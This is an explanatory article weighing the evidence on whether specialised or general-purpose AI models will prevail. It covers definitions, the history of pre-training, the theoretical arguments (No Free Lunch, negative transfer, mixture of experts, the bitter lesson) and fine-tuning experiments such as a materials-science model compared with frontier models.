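# Specialised and general AI models: the evidence on which will prevail

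## What specialised and general models are, and the claim that the general model is fading

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on data instead of writing out its rules. Some models do one job, such as forecasting the weather, transcribing speech or playing chess. Others, including those behind the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to almost anything a person can type. Researchers and regulators call these general-purpose models, and the most capable at any given time are called frontier models. For several years, the companies behind the frontier models have tried to build one model that does everything. Some researchers, investors and journalists now argue that this aim is fading and that work is passing to specialised models, which are built or trained further for one field, task or medium.

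The line between specialised and general models is partly a convention. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard for developers to apply, the European Commission added a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or images or video from a text prompt. A model that took ten times as much computation to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, as does a chess or weather model trained with that much computation. The Commission put language first because, in its view, a model trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and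 reason, and no other medium brings so wide a range of abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a looser test, under which a system is general-purpose if it performs many kinds of task or if people can adapt it to do so, though self-driving cars still count as narrow.

### How a model gets its abilities

Developers build a language model from a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a very large collection of text. They hide parts of the text and have the network predict what is missing. This is usually the next word, though some methods hide words in the middle of a passage, as *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) explains. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces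 a base model. Developers measure the text in tokens, small units of a word or less, and now use trillions of them.

Fine-tuning permanently changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand contracts with a correct summary of each. A user can also steer a model without changing it, by putting instructions and a few worked examples into the request. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as a separate method, in-context learning, and notes that it takes less computation because it doesn't update the parameters.

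In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers do not supply the right answer. The score can come from human preferences between two replies or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers usually do this after pre-training, as part of the stage they call post-training.

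A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare models. *The myth of the monolith* (2025), by Cameron Kerry and Saurabh Mishra of the Brookings Institution, an American policy research body, draws on a public collection of benchmark results covering more than 20,000 tasks. Scores can mislead, for example when the test questions were already in the training data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites work that found this problem in four of eight widely used benchmarks for data in tables.

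### A ladder of specialisation

Specialisation comes in degrees, and four of them matter here.

The most thoroughly specialised model is one that its developers train from scratch for one task. Often they also design the network around the problem. Rezaee gives the example of image networks that treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and of networks for graphs (sets of points joined by links) whose output does not depend on the order in which the points are listed. Because such assumptions are built into the network, the model does not have to learn the same regularities from data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and its weather model GraphCast are both specialised in this way.

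One step further down, developers adapt a base model to a domain through more pre-training on the field's texts, fine-tuning, or both. The boundary with the step above is blurred. ConfliBERT, a language model for political scientists who study armed conflict, gets its specialisation from pre-training on texts from the field. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares that approach with fine-tuning the latest general model on the task.

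Distillation produces a third kind of model, a small one trained on a larger model's outputs to do one job. It is cheap to run but may do very little outside that job.

The lightest way to specialise a general model is to leave its parameters unchanged and add software around it. The software can search a company's documents and insert the relevant passages into the request (retrieval-augmented generation), or let the model call a calculator, a database or another program. *DBES* (2026) describes a common "general-then-specialized" pathway, in which a general model first works out the task and its context, and fine-tuning or retrieval then brings the result up to professional standard.

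So at most levels of specialisation, the specialised product contains a general model or descends from one. Only a system trained from scratch is a full rival to general models. When someone reports that a specialised model has beaten a general one, it matters a good deal which level of specialisation the winner had. The lightest level adds a complication, which Rezaee calls orchestration. If a language model hands a forecasting problem to a forecasting program, the program still does the forecasting, and the language model directs it without replacing it.

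### From one-task systems to GPT-3

Until about 2020, nearly every celebrated AI system was highly specialised. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, at the board game Go, which was the only thing it could do. Language researchers similarly used separate models for translation, sorting reviews into good and bad, and answering questions.

Pre-training weakened the pattern in stages. From 2018, researchers could train a base model once and reuse it, but they still fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. OpenAI's first GPT model worked this way, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). GPT-2's results hinted that one model could do several tasks without fine-tuning.

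GPT-3 tested that hint at scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained a model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest language model before it. Without changing its parameters, they gave it tasks with only an instruction, with one worked example, or with as many examples as would fit into the request, typically 10 to 100. Performance with several examples rose steeply as models grew. This gave companies a reason to spend more on size, since a bigger model would improve at many tasks at once. Developers began to retire separate text-processing models. Kerry and Mishra note that in customer-service chatbots, a generative model now often handles classification, retrieval and personalisation, which used to need a model each.

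### The dispute of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later, people began to ask who would own the technology and how many models there would be. The high cost of these models suggested there would be few. Gizmodo's *There won't actually be that many powerful AI models to choose from* reported that some researchers estimated the cost of training each of the largest models at about $1 billion, excluding the cost of running it, and thought the industry might consolidate as other parts of the technology business had.

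Other researchers thought the same costs would push buyers away from the largest models. Hazy Research (2023), a group at Stanford University, estimated that a model built for one specific task could be 100 or 1,000 times more efficient than large general models, and questioned whether sorting loan documents requires a model that can also write limericks. That August, in a talk titled *Build an Ecosystem, Not a Monolith*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel proposed a collaborative ecosystem of specialist models. He was more confident about its efficiency than its quality, saying it "would likely be dramatically more efficient and could be significantly more effective".

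In *Does one large model rule them all?* (2023), Maithra Raghu, Eric Schmidt and Matei Zaharia did not expect fewer than five organisations, each with a large general model, to dominate AI. They also did not expect those models to be the critical component in every significant advance and product. Raghu worked at Samaya AI, Schmidt had run Google, and Zaharia was a founder of Databricks, which sells software for companies that want to use AI on their own data.

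Their main prediction is based on a curve that ranks every piece of work AI could help with by its value. They put a few very valuable, well-defined workflows at the top, including coding assistants, visual content creation, search and writing assistants. Below these is a long tail of odd jobs, such as sorting one firm's support requests. They thought specialised systems would prevail at the top and general models in the tail. They conceded that this looks counterintuitive, since the most advanced abilities seemed to come from general models.

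Their first reason was quality, which they illustrated with self-driving cars. If a future GPT had remarkable driving-related skills, engineers could not replace a whole existing system overnight, so they would add the new model as one component. Tests would then show gaps specific to driving, and engineers would close them with parts made for driving. Eventually those parts would either replace the general model or surround it. They also argued that developers can act on user feedback more easily when they control the whole system, and that owners of valuable private data will not hand it to an outside lab for training. Finally, they argued that published research and falling computing costs soon make expensive models cheap for everyone.

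Raghu and colleagues hedged on that last point. If costs rose tenfold and usefulness rose in proportion, they expected a small number of very expensive general models to survive, serving the long tail much as cloud computing serves businesses, but they said it was hard to predict whether this would happen. Their prediction is also loose, because a "specialised AI system" in their sense may have a general model inside it. A coding assistant built around a frontier model would count as a success both for their forecast and for anyone who had bet on the frontier model.

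### The claim in four parts

In 2023 the dispute was about whether a single general model would prevail, but by late 2025 critics claimed that it was already fading. The Economist's *Faith in God-like large language models is waning* reported in September 2025 that businesses were finding less all-knowing alternatives, and likened new releases to routine phone upgrades. That comparison looks weaker now, because five months later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded continued gains, above all in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. *There will be no god model*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, argues against what it calls the "god model" thesis, that one general-purpose model will become good enough to absorb all knowledge work, along with the businesses that sell software for it. The firm funds start-ups that make such software, so it has a stake in the thesis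 being false. It replies that the big labs have a stake in the thesis being true, since they must raise enormous sums.

Put as strongly as the critics would wish, the fading claim has four parts, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. On a narrow task, a specialised model beats the general-purpose models of its day.
2. General ability is splitting up. Models gain one skill without gaining the rest, and no single ranking of them holds across tasks.
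3. Video and other media follow a path of their own, with separate models and separate methods.
4. Companies and users divide their work among many models and have stopped looking for one.

The online essay *The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence* makes the boldest claim about narrow tasks, that fine-tuned models with eight billion parameters often outperform general models 10 to 100 times their size. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. Shane Eleniak, product chief at the broadband company Calix, made the practical case to Mills (2026), in *Bigger AI models aren't always better*, by comparing the choice to hiring either a talented generalist who has the manuals or a mechanic trained to diagnose and repair the particular fault. A fair test should therefore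 compare models of the same date and give the general model the documents, tools and examples that a sensible user would supply.

The idea of splitting ability needs a sharper definition before anyone can test it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes the work of improving a model's knowledge as piecemeal, but a model could improve piece by piece and still end up better at everything. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), a study of software that chooses a model for each request, has a usable test. Give each model *i* a single capability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty dⱼ. The chance that the model answers correctly is then

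σ(θᵢ − dⱼ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the Rasch model. If models have real specialities, the formula will predict badly until it gains another term:

σ(θᵢ − dⱼ + pᵢ·fⱼ).

Here fⱼ is a list of the question's features, and pᵢ is a list of the model's particular strengths on them. The more the extra term improves predictions of answers left out of the fitting, the more the models have specialised.

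The investor Justine Moore argued in *There is no God Tier video model* (2025) that the video field had stopped producing a new all-round leader every week. At a 2026 conference session that AI Engineer (2026) summarised, a speaker named Gu imagined that video generation and text reasoning would eventually end up in one model, but saw plenty still to gain from connecting separate models.

In *How OpenAI Builds for 800 Million Weekly Users* (2025), a podcast by the investment firm a16z, Sherwin Wu, head of engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, discussed the company's shift from a single general-purpose model to a portfolio of specialised systems. A speaker in the episode said that even inside OpenAI the old expectation of one model for everything had "definitely completely changed". Among buyers, the chip designer Arm told Fortune (2025) that it is not tied to any one model and writes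 custom extensions on top of language models for specific uses. However, Kerry and Mishra, who want governments to treat AI as plural, concede that generative tools are rapidly absorbing functions that specialised systems used to perform.

### Three contests

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions, which can have different answers. Some ask which model is best at a task, some ask which model does it acceptably for the least money, and others ask which approach makes AI more capable over time.

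Rezaee likewise distinguishes eight meanings of "replace". For example, a general model may match a specialist's accuracy but need far more data, computing power or money, or fail on unfamiliar inputs. In one study in the review, Tan and colleagues removed or replaced the language model in three well-known forecasting systems. Across thirteen datasets, the simpler versions did better in most comparisons, with a tiny fraction of the parameters and up to a thousand times less computing time. Anyone who looked only at the original systems' accuracy would have wrongly attributed it to the language model. The result covers only those three designs.

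Cost also depends on volume. Foundation Capital points out that a specialised model may make no sense for a task that comes up a thousand times, but for one that comes up millions of times, a small saving on each run can pay for the model. A company can therefore switch to a small model without judging whether it is more capable than a general one.

Capability growth is the hardest of the three to observe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements come increasingly from post-training, which includes refining models for specific tasks, but more computing power for the initial, general training also continues to help. Both sides can therefore cite part of this finding.

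ConfliBERT is a language model pre-trained on conflict reporting. When it was built, the best general model of its type, BERT, had been trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, and ConfliBERT's specialised training gave it an obvious advantage in vocabulary. ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 600 times as many, including a great deal of text about wars because the web contains so much of it. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* concludes that domain-specific pre-training becomes less valuable as general models improve, and advises political scientists to fine-tune the newest general model instead of building another ConfliBERT every few years. It adds that some tasks will always be beyond general models. A researcher who takes the advice still ends up with a specialised model, which may well be the best one for the job, but most of the improvement will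 have come from general training.

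## The theoretical arguments for and against a single general model

General training caught up with a specialised model in the case of ConfliBERT, but one case cannot show whether this will keep happening. Some researchers have looked for a theoretical answer in the mathematics of learning and in the limits on what any machine can do with finite resources.

The fullest recent argument for specialists is a February 2026 paper by Goldfeder and three colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. It criticises the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several leading AI companies are pursuing. AGI has many definitions, but a common one is an AI that can do everything a human can. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this definition treats humans as the model of generality, when humans are specialists too.

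### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive. Chess feels harder than walking, but programmers found it much easier to automate, a reversal that researchers call Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, plays far worse than programs that are not especially difficult to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only in comparison with other people.

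Their argument about machines starts from the fact that any system has finite energy. A system that uses all its energy on a few tasks should do them better than one that spreads the same amount over many, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each falls towards zero. They draw a parallel with biology, where a species that copes with many habitats never has the ideal traits for any one of them. They also point out that planning in arbitrary environments quickly becomes intractable in the worst case, while an agent for a restricted set of environments can exploit their regularities.

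The scarcity argument is valid under its assumptions, but it compares systems with equal budgets, and the companies behind frontier models usually spend far more than the makers of specialised ones. It also assumes that training on one task does not improve performance on others. If much of what a model learns from contracts also helps it with medical notes, the effective budget for each task does not shrink in proportion to the number of tasks.

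Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI, meaning a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up a new skill. This is still a very general ambition, but the generality lies in what the system can learn rather than in what it can already do. They also think that specialising in many fields requires generic knowledge, which they would get from self-supervised learning, the training on unlabelled data that produces a base model. A developer who pre-trained one broad model and turned it into a hundred specialists would be following much of their advice.

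They would not build that model the way language models are built today, and they doubt that any single architecture will prevail. One of their objections is that a language model produces its answer token by token, so errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong and no error can be corrected later, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. But models can notice and correct their mistakes, and the formula is hard to reconcile with the gains in autonomous work that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded. The objection would also apply equally to a specialised language model.

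The best-known objection came before the paper. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a term from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter for the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this.

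Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, which they think is far from obvious, a real brain has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they cannot see their blind spots.

That is true, but the share of all possible problems a system can solve is an odd measure of its ability. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes or a no to every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, and almost all of them are random lists that nobody would want to learn. A system could fail on nearly all of them and still do everything that matters to anyone. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this when they limit their goal to tasks with some use. Hassabis's position has the opposite weakness, since what a system could learn with unlimited time is a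 poor guide to what a company can train on a budget. He also conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the range of problems it is learning. Both sides therefore accept some specialisation, but they disagree about how wide that range can become before quality suffers.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument based on the No Free Lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the first of these in the 1990s. It shows that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases outside their training data.

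A small example shows why. Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the inputs, all equally likely. One learner always guesses that C has the same label as B, and another always guesses the opposite.

| True labels of A, B, C | Guess: same as B | Guess: opposite of B |
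|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and all 16 possible rules for this problem give the same score. Once a learner has seen two labels, two of the eight labellings remain possible, one with a 0 for C and one with a 1, so any guess is right in exactly one of them.

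The no-free-lunch theorem, often cited against general learners, gives specialised ones no advantage. It assumes that every possible problem is equally likely. If every possible set of protein shapes were equally likely, a network designed for proteins would predict them no better on average than a network designed for something else.

Wolpert's result depends entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald point out that the assumption amounts to saying that nothing can be learned, because however many labels a learner has seen, the next is still a coin toss. They see no reason to grant it, and say that it is up to Wolpert to defend it. They accept a weaker result, that any fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another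 rule does well. Every learner must therefore start with some assumption about the world, which researchers call an inductive bias, but the weaker result does not require this assumption to be narrow.

Wolpert does not believe that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it actually meets. He also warns critics of the theorem that showing real problems to be unevenly distributed does not by itself justify any particular method. The three-input example illustrates this. Suppose the two labellings in which all labels agree have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six share the remaining half equally. The learner that copies B is then right two times in three, and its opposite one time in three. If labellings in which C differs from B were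 more likely, the second learner would be right more often. A defender of general learners therefore has to show that the distribution of real problems favours one learner across many fields.

### Why real problems are not random

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses Kolmogorov complexity to examine the theorem, which treats all problems as equally likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because one short line of code will print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern and the program has to include the whole list. Nearly all random data are like the coin flips, and the chance that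 a program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string can output it is below 1 in 500,000. If all problems are equally likely, almost every problem drawn will therefore be noise.

Goldblum and colleagues found that real data are far from random. They used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary image and tabular datasets, and most shrank well below the size that random labels would need. To test whether networks also favour simplicity, they took networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables, including records of airline delays and clicks, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks did well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, which made the design wrong for the data. The researchers attribute almost all of this success to a preference for simple solutions. Similarly, GPT-3 gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probabilities than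 complex ones, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random parameters, tended to produce simple sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the common advice that small datasets need small models. GoogLeNet, a compact image network, does well on small image datasets, and the larger ViT-B/16 does better on a big one. The researchers blended the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, and the blend did well on both sizes of dataset. In principle, software could also choose the model. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a developer tested 100 million candidates on 20,000 cases and picked the best, there would be a better than 99% chance that its true error rate was within 3.4 percentage points of its measured one.

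Wolpert had objected in 2020 that earlier attempts to refute his theorem with the theory of short programs only assumed that simple problems are more likely. Goldblum and colleagues answer this objection better than their predecessors did, because they measured the simplicity of real datasets, though nobody can measure datasets not yet collected. They also admit that the transformer, the network design behind almost all language models, does a bounded amount of computing for each input, so it cannot carry out many simple procedures that need more steps.

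Goldblum and colleagues make a strong case that different fields don't each need their own kind of learner. The larger gap in this argument for a single general model is that it concerns learning methods, not trained models. A developer who trains the same network design once on airline delays and once on clicks ends up with two specialised models. Whether a single set of parameters should serve every field depends on how tasks affect each other when they share parameters.

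### When tasks compete for the same parameters

Tasks that share parameters can help each other (transfer) or interfere with each other (negative transfer). Negative transfer is the other main support for the claim that specialised models will prevail. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to tasks competing for a network's capacity or pulling its parameters in opposite directions.

Both causes appear in a model with a single adjustable number, *w*. Let the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, be (*w* − 1)² on the first task and (*w* + 1)² on the second. The loss is lowest at *w* = 1 on the first task and at *w* = −1 on the second. A developer who trains one model on both tasks minimises the sum of the losses, 2*w*² + 2, which is smallest at *w* = 0. Each task then has a loss of 1, and any change to *w* that lowers one loss raises the other. Two separate models, one for each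 task, would each reach a loss of 0.

If the shared model is given a second number, *v*, it can use *w* + *v* on the first task and *w* − *v* on the second. With *w* = 0 and *v* = 1, both losses fall to 0, so the tasks no longer conflict. This works only if the model can identify the task, but the wording of a request to a language model usually makes that clear.

Sharing can also help when the best value is the same for both tasks and the model has to estimate it from noisy examples. If the tasks have equally many examples of the same quality, pooling them halves the variance of the estimate, so the shared model will tend to beat both specialists.

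On this reasoning, negative transfer occurs because networks are too small, and it should fade as they grow. This happens in translation. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) compared models that translate between one pair of languages with models that also learn others. For a language pair that supplied 15 million examples, a fifth of the training data, learning other languages severely harmed performance in models with 11 million or 44 million parameters. The harm vanished at 176 million, and at about 700 million the multilingual model was clearly better. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's Whisper, reports the same reversal in speech recognition. Small models that learned many languages and tasks did worse on English than small English-only models trained with the same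 amount of computation, while the largest did better than their English-only counterparts.

There are two reasons to be cautious about extrapolating from this. In the translation experiments, the size of the model relative to its data was what mattered, so a model with four times the parameters and four times the examples had no advantage. Developers of frontier models keep adding data, media and skills, so a bigger network does not necessarily have more spare capacity. Languages also have a great deal in common, while protein structures and household chores may share much less.

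Making a model larger doesn't remove the penalty for sharing it between languages either. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The penalty for adding languages shrank in larger models, but a multilingual model still needed more computation than a single-language one to reach the same loss, most of all in English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from it. So a developer can often make a general model as good as a specialist by making it bigger, but the specialist may still take less computation to train.

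Separate parameters can weaken transfer. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) found that giving each language its own module inside a shared network improved the model within each language but made it worse at applying what it had learned in one language to another without further examples.

### Experts inside one model

The number *v* is a little piece of specialised machinery inside a shared model. Many large language models contain specialised machinery on a far greater scale, in a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model passes each token through a long series of layers, and part of each layer is a block of parameters that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces that block with many smaller ones, the experts, and uses only a few of them at a time:

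1. The layer receives *x*, a list of numbers that represents one token in its context.
2. A small component, the gate, computes a score for every expert from *x* and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. The layer keeps the experts with the largest weights and leaves the rest idle for this token.
4. Each chosen expert computes an output from *x*. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's weight and adds up the results.

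In symbols, *y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight, and the sum includes only the chosen experts. If the gate chooses two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.3, and their outputs are 2 and −1, then *y* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.9.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters in which the gate chose 8 of 128 experts for each token, so each token used only about 1 billion. Training adjusts the gate and the experts together to predict the next token, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. It usually adds a penalty if the gate relies too heavily on a few of them.

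Goldfeder and colleagues count this design as evidence for their side, calling it a technological acknowledgment that a network can't serve all tasks with the same parameters. They say such models do best "through internal specialization". Their argument requires the experts to divide the work by subject, and in ordinary models they mostly don't. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, recorded which experts three such models used on exam questions from nine fields, including mathematics, law and biomedicine. In a typical layer, the same two to five experts took a large share of the total weight, up to 70.5%, whatever the field. These experts appeared to handle grammar and the framing of questions, while specialised vocabulary was spread among the others.

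Switching off this group of experts in a single layer of one model reduced its share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. There was no comparison with switching off other experts at random, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. All the questions came from one multiple-choice exam, and the main measurements were taken at the last token of each question, where the format may matter more than the subject. A supplementary test on web text reduces this concern.

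Experts can specialise by subject if the training pushes them to. *EMO* required all the tokens of a document to draw on the same limited pool of experts, since a document usually stays on one subject. Groups of experts formed for fields such as mathematics and code, without any labels on the documents. When only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a field were kept, the model lost about 1 percentage point on a broad knowledge test, while an ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10. When only an eighth were kept, the model lost 3 points and the ordinary mixture lost 15.

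Still, this specialisation did not make the whole model better. With all its experts available, EMO scored 42.8% on that test against 42.4% for the ordinary version, but it was slightly behind on most of the other tests, including one of school mathematics. The specialisation did make it possible to run a small part of the model on its own, which saves memory. Mixture of experts is therefore weak evidence that specialised models will prevail. It shows that one general model can contain specialised parts, and that ordinary versions work well with rather little specialisation by subject. The parts are also trained together on the same broad data, which is very different from a company training a separate model for each field.

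Earlier attempts specialised the experts by hand, sorting the training data into fields and training an expert on each. Wang, Bhagia and Min judge that this restricts what the model can learn and lowers its overall performance. Letting the training find the divisions worked better than having people impose them, as has often happened in AI.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. In his account, building in expert knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. People on both sides of the dispute now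 cite the essay.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

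Supporters of general models take the bitter lesson to mean that specialised designs give only a temporary advantage. DeepMind's 2022 paper *A Generalist Agent*, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, describes a historical tendency for generic models to eventually overtake specialised ones because they make better use of computation. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but deny that it counts against specialisation. They distinguish knowledge of a field from focus on it, arguing that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system like AlphaFold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

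Goldfeder and colleagues are closer to what Sutton wrote. The chess and Go programs he cites were highly specialised, and they won because they used general methods, search and learning, with a great deal of computation. His essay is about how to build a system and does not address how many jobs that system should do.

*A Generalist Agent* makes a reasonable argument about what happened next, though. The lesson favours whoever can use the most computation, and a general model can spread the cost of a huge training run over thousands of uses, which few specialised models can. Specialised models that depend on hand-built knowledge are therefore likely to lose their lead, as ConfliBERT did. A specialised model has a better chance in a field that can use enormous amounts of computation by itself. Go was such a field, because a program could play against itself as often as its owners could afford,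 and a rule decided who had won.

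## Experiments that specialise a general model and measure the gain

Tasks can help or harm each other, so we can't tell from theory alone whether specialising a model will bring a large gain, a small one or a loss. Researchers test this by training a general model further on one field and measuring the change. Their experiments bear most directly on the first part of the fading claim, which is about narrow tasks.

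### What a fair test needs

Suppose a company reports that its legal model beat a general one by ten points on questions about contracts. The legal training may have caused the gap, but so may a larger network, a better prompt, or test questions that were already in the model's training data. A fair test of the legal training rules out those other explanations.

The cleanest way to measure the gain is to score the same base model before and after the extra training, so that nothing else differs. If researchers compare two different models instead, the models should be close in size and release date, because larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything. The prompts should also match, because if only one model gets worked examples, they may account for the difference in scores. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and leaving that feature off puts them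 at a disadvantage.

The test items have to be new to the model. Keeping the questions out of the training data isn't enough, because a model trained on the study behind a question may have memorised the answer. Where the material allows it, a good safeguard is to train on older cases and test on newer ones. This also matches how people will use the model, on cases that are newer than its training data.

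A specialised model can pass all these checks, improve a great deal and still be worse than a general model that anyone can rent. The test therefore also needs to include a current frontier model, with the same information and sensible settings, and the gap between the two models has to be larger than chance would produce. On a test of 330 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

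### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model, but for a large model this takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method, and much of the recent work on small specialised models relies on it. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For each such matrix *W*, Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, gives the replacement as

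*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*.

Training leaves *W* unchanged and adjusts only *B* and *A*, two much smaller matrices. If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, so their product has the same shape as *W*. The developer chooses the rank *r*, and γ is a fixed number that scales the change.

The saving comes from the small rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 64, *B* and *A* hold 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 numbers each, or 524,288 together, about 3% as many as the full matrix.

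However, *BA* cannot represent every possible change to *W*. With a rank of 1, for example, every row of *BA* is a multiple of the single row in *A*. Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this limit matters little for specialisation. A base model needs its huge number of parameters to store patterns from tens of trillions of tokens. Later training uses far less data on narrower subjects, so a small update can store what the model learns.

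Rosenblat (2026) notes in *When Smaller Models Win* that LoRA also has a practical advantage, because a hosting company can load a customer's small add-on onto a base model it already runs for everyone else. A model specialised with LoRA is thus a general model with an add-on, *BA*, and removing *BA* restores the general model.

### A materials model level with GPT-6-Astra

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough experiment in specialising a general model. The team, mainly from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the company Shanghai Mataria Technology, wrote 330 multiple-choice problems from real materials research, and specialists in each field reviewed them. In one problem, the model is given the measured strengths of seven braided carbon-fibre composites and has to choose the strength of another.

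Many problems have several correct options. A model gets full marks for choosing exactly the right set, half marks for choosing only some of the right options and no wrong ones, and zero if it chooses any wrong option.

The researchers started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. They specialised it in three steps:

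1. They continued its pre-training on 10.94 billion tokens. About four-fifths came from materials research, and the rest was general text, mathematics and code.
2. They fine-tuned it on 133,000 examples of questions and tasks, of which only 23,000 concerned materials.
3. They added small modules and trained them by distillation. A frozen copy of the model read each problem together with evidence from the study, and the modules learned to produce the same answers without the evidence.

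With the same prompts and settings, the score rose from 36.7% to 55.4% after specialisation. GPT-6-Astra, the strongest general model in the test, scored 53.7% at its highest reasoning setting, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 58.4%. The specialised model therefore matched GPT-6-Astra but did not clearly beat it. It was well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 47.3%.

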